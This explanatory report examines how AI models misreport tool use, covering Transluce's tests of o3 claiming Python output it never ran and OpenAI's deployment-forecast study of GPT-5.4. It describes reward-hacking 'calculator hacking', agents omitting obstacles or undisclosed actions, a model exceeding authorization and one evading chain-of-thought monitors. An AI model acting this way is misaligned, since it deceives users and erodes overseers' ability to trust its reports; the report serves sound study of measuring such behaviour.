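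To test reports of tool use, a tester could force tool calls on some problems and prevent them on others, then ask the model in a copy of each conversation how it got its answer. Some questions should be neutral and others leading, such as "You did that in your head, didn't you?" The tester could also delete the record of a real call or insert a fake one. If the model's report matches the edited record, the report is based on the context and is only as reliable as that record.

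Reports of unwritten computation are harder to test because the tester needs an independent account of what the network did. Researchers could start with open models, removing the 28 neurons that Llama 3.1-8B uses for addition, or suppressing one of the paths in a similar model, and then asking the model how it got its answer. If it describes carrying the 1 regardless of which parts of the network are working, its explanation doesn't depend on how it added the numbers.

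## False claims about tools in testing and everyday use

A false claim about a tool is easiest to recognize when the model has no tools. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without a code tool, so any claim by the model that it had run code was false.

### Python output without Python

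In one conversation, a user asked for a modular exponentiation, which is the remainder when a large power is divided by another number. o3 answered 505690622 and presented the number as Python output that it had re-verified. When the user gave a different number, 408138267, o3 dropped its original answer.

The claim about Python would have been false even if o3's number had been right. o3 may have made a mistake while calculating in its hidden chain of thought, or it may have guessed. Its number doesn't show which, because an early slip in repeated squaring usually leads to an unrelated remainder. Here, o3's number and the user's share only one digit in the same place, the 0. If the user's number was correct, the divisor was larger than 408,138,267, so a random guess had less than one chance in 408 million of being right.

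A user who couldn't compare the answer with another number would have seen only a precise figure, the name of a reliable tool and an assurance that the model had checked its work.

To find more cases, Transluce used automated investigators, language models instructed to talk to o3 and draw out false claims. It collected 400 to 2,000 conversations for each setting and had another model grade them. Because o3 had no tool for running code, any claim to have run code was false, so the grader only had to identify such claims.

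Transluce counted 71 claims by o3 that it had used a laptop outside the chat. These claims are harder to refute with a log than claims about the built-in Python tool, because a user might think the log doesn't cover the laptop. But o3 could not have used a laptop unless a runtime connected it to one.

Other models made false claims about code too. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models did so more often than its GPT models of the time.

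### Three possible causes

Transluce proposed several explanations. They are hypotheses, which an outside lab could not test by retraining the model.

One possible explanation for these false claims is that training rewarded correct outcomes. If a model earns a reward only when its final answer is right, a confident guess sometimes earns it, while admitting that it can't do the calculation never does. Training might also reward a convincing description of the method, if graders find an answer more believable when it names a tool. OpenAI's later work on confessions addresses these incentives by rewarding an honest account separately from the answer.

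Another possible explanation is that o3 trained with tools it didn't have in Transluce's tests. A model that has often called Python and reported the result may keep writing such reports when it can't run Python. If so, it should make fewer false claims about using Python when Python is available.

The last possible explanation is that OpenAI's system deletes the model's hidden chain of thought between turns, so the model may invent a method when a user later asks how it got an answer. This might account for false answers to follow-up questions, but not for a false claim in the same reply as the number, when the chain of thought is still in the context.

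The comparison between models doesn't separate these causes, because the o-series models differed from the GPT models in several ways, including their training and their hidden chains of thought. A better test would keep the chain of thought in the context and ask the same follow-up questions. If the model made just as many false claims, deleting the chain of thought could not be the main cause.

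### How OpenAI measured everyday conversations

Transluce's investigators were looking for false claims, so their results show how readily o3 made them under pressure, not how often ordinary users encounter them. OpenAI has data on ordinary use. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their main aim was to forecast how a new model would behave before its release. For GPT-5.4, the method worked like this:

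1. The researchers took conversations between real users and the previous model, GPT-5.2. They picked user messages at random and removed everything that came after them.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote a new reply to each message.
3. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 types of misbehavior. The share of replies it flagged for each type became the forecast.
4. After GPT-5.4's release, the same graders examined its real replies to users, which gave the actual rate.

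When checking for false claims about tools and other kinds of deception, the grader read the raw chain of thought as well as the reply. It judged only the last reply in each conversation sample.

After the release, the researchers improved their method and made some of the forecasts. They finalized the forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

Several of the 20 categories are relevant to working out where a number came from. The rates below are per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one model reply.

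| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstated tool output or an invented tool result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Calculating with the browser tool while appearing to have searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | A false claim to have finished the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
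| Concealing uncertainty | Uncertain information presented as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Claimed physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

The rates for the two categories about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the other three changed little or fell. GPT-5.4's actual rate of lying about tools was about one reply in 480, compared with one in 1,540 for GPT-5.2.

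The category "lying about tools" covers more than lies, because its definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A model that invents a Python result belongs in it, but so might one that receives 460422837 from Python and writes 460,418,237 by mistake. An estimate presented as an exact product might instead count as concealing uncertainty, and o3's claim about a laptop would fit under claimed possessions.

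Before the release, OpenAI piloted the method with an earlier set of forecasts. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI interpreted those forecasts as a sign that very significant increases in misbehavior were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Whether a rise from 0.07% to 0.21% of replies is very significant depends on the standard. The increase is small compared with the number of honest replies, but in a service with a hundred million replies a day, the number flagged daily would rise from about 65,000 to about 207,000.

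### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model sends a calculation to its browser tool and then behaves as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues describe this as a new form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing the work the credit was for. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In its system card, OpenAI calls it "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model was avoiding having to name its sources.

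Here is an invented example. A user asks the model to check a supplier's website and work out the current price of 74,829 parts. The model assumes that a part costs $61.53 and uses the browser tool to multiply. The log might contain this entry:

```
tool      browser
input     74829 * 61.53
output    4604228.37
status    completed
```

The model then reports a total of $4,604,228.37 as though it had looked up the price, but it never visited the supplier's website, and the price could be out of date or made up. A signed receipt would still confirm that the model called the tool, that the multiplication is exact, and that the number in the answer matches the tool's output.

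Anyone who only counts browser calls would take this call as evidence of research, but its input field contains a calculation and no search terms or web address. An auditor therefore has to compare what the tool did with what the reply implies, which may require judgment when the reply doesn't explicitly mention a search.

o3 claimed a calculation by a tool that it didn't have. In calculator hacking, a tool really does the calculation, and the model gives the impression that it did something else. A check for missing tool calls would catch o3's claim but not this behavior.

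Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of regenerated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. Because the test was retrospective and concerned one fairly common behavior, it doesn't establish how well the audit would find rarer ones. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehavior.

### Why the forecast missed it

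The forecast for lying about tools was only 4% too low, but the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a much better forecast for calculator hacking (11.0) but a much worse one for lying about tools (65.0, less than a third of the actual rate).

Such a forecast can be wrong because people may send the new model different questions from those they sent the old one, or because the test environment may differ from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to messages from its own users. This kept the questions the same, so any remaining difference from the actual rates came mainly from the environment.

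The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that without its effect, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main problem, a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT.

Tools make realistic tests harder to build because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website or a folder of files. The team tried to solve this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by having a language model simulate the tools. Another model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code,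 past tool results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A test for false claims that uses made-up tool results could have the same problem as the GPT-5.4 forecast. The measured rate may be low only because the test lacks whatever prompts false claims in the real product.

### How to read a rate per 100,000 turns

The rate of 206.8 per 100,000 counts every kind of reply, including poems, recipes and translations that have nothing to do with tools. It is not the probability that a particular claim about a tool is false. To find that, you would need to know how many replies contain such a claim, which the study doesn't report. The answer could vary a great deal:

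| Share of replies that describe a tool's result | Share of those descriptions that are false |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% |
| 5% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 1.0% |

The left-hand column is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the grader is right and that every flagged reply describes a tool's result. If GPT-5.4 tells a user that it ran Python, the chance that this is false could therefore be much higher than 0.2%.

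The same problem affects comparisons between models. If GPT-5.4 described tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2 and reported them just as accurately, its rate of false claims would triple. The rise probably came from the model rather than from a change in what users ask, because graders flagged GPT-5.4 at almost the same rate in real use as when it replied to messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. The rise could reflect more tool use, less accurate reporting or both.

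Grading errors also matter more when the behavior is rare. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest replies, it would add about 100 false cases per 100,000, nearly half of GPT-5.4's rate for lying about tools. The grader could also miss real cases. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect.

Some of the rates are based on few cases. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If each contributed one reply, a rate of 11.0 per 100,000 means about 22 cases of calculator hacking. Chance alone could easily have produced anything from 14 to 33 cases, or 7 to 16.5 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is still well above that range.

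In the median category, rates also varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI adds to each conversation may be partly responsible, so a difference between two models isn't always due to the models.

The sample leaves out much of the work in which arithmetic matters. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, the API and any conversation with attached files. A request to total an uploaded spreadsheet, for example, isn't in the data. Developers can use the API to run a model with no tools, as Transluce did with o3, and the study doesn't measure how often models make false claims there.

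Outsiders can attempt a rougher version of the study with public data. Williams and colleagues regenerated replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. Outside researchers usually can't read the raw chain of thought. For deception and related categories, the average error was a factor of 3.1 without the chain of thought and 2.5 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

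### Provoked and everyday rates

Transluce's results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Transluce used conversations designed to draw out false claims from a model without a code tool, while OpenAI sampled ordinary replies from a product with tools.

A long conversation gives a model several chances to make a false claim, so the rate per conversation can be higher than the rate per turn. At 206.8 flagged replies per 100,000 turns, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one, if the replies were independent.

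OpenAI's data on other kinds of misbehavior show how much higher rates can be in testing than in everyday use. Its "challenging prompts" are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies to 21% of the prompts chosen to test for harassment, but its rate in everyday use was 63.4 per 100,000, about 330 times lower. OpenAI had no equivalent set of prompts for false claims about tools, so nobody can use this factor to convert Transluce's results into an everyday rate.

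Rates measured on challenging prompts also don't reliably show whether a problem is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the everyday rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, while the regenerated conversations predicted it in 12. For example, help with violent wrongdoing became less common in everyday use between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but more common on the challenging prompts.

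Models can also recognize many tests, which might change how they behave. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 99.93% of those based on AIME mathematics problems as tests, compared with 5.38% of ordinary conversations. Exam-style questions were one of the main clues. A bare request for 74,829 × 6,153 may also look like a test to a model, so its account of how it got the answer may differ from the one it would give someone preparing an invoice.

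Provoked tests are still useful for finding out what a model can claim. A behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, even if the sample represents ordinary use well.

### Newer models

The everyday rates above end with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's more recent system cards focus on agents, which may make many tool calls before reporting back, and include tests for misleading reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes tests called "Broken Search Tool" and "Coding Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, also lists "Blocker Deception".

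GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several respects. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. The flags covered many kinds of misbehavior, so they don't show how often either model made false claims about tools.

The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse at reporting its own work, and OpenAI shelved its release in late September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes cases in which the model did not accurately disclose which actions it had or had not performed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in "how it communicates back to the user" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1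 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The reports give no rates, but the decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to help stop a release.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) probably covers this behavior.

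An agent can mislead a user without saying anything false if it leaves out an obstacle it met. Suppose an agent has to price an order for 74,829 parts but can't open the price list. It assumes $60 per part, calls Python and reports a total of $4,489,740. Python ran, and the multiplication is correct. But if the agent doesn't mention the missing price list, the user will probably take the total for a real quotation, when it is an estimate based on an assumed price. The log would help if it recorded both the failed attempt to open the file and the successful calculation.

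Future rates of lying about tools may be harder to interpret because the graders rely partly on the chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information there, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. If a later model has a lower rate, its replies may describe its tool use more accurately, or its chain of thought may contain less evidence for the grader. Comparing the replies directly with the log of tool calls would help show which.
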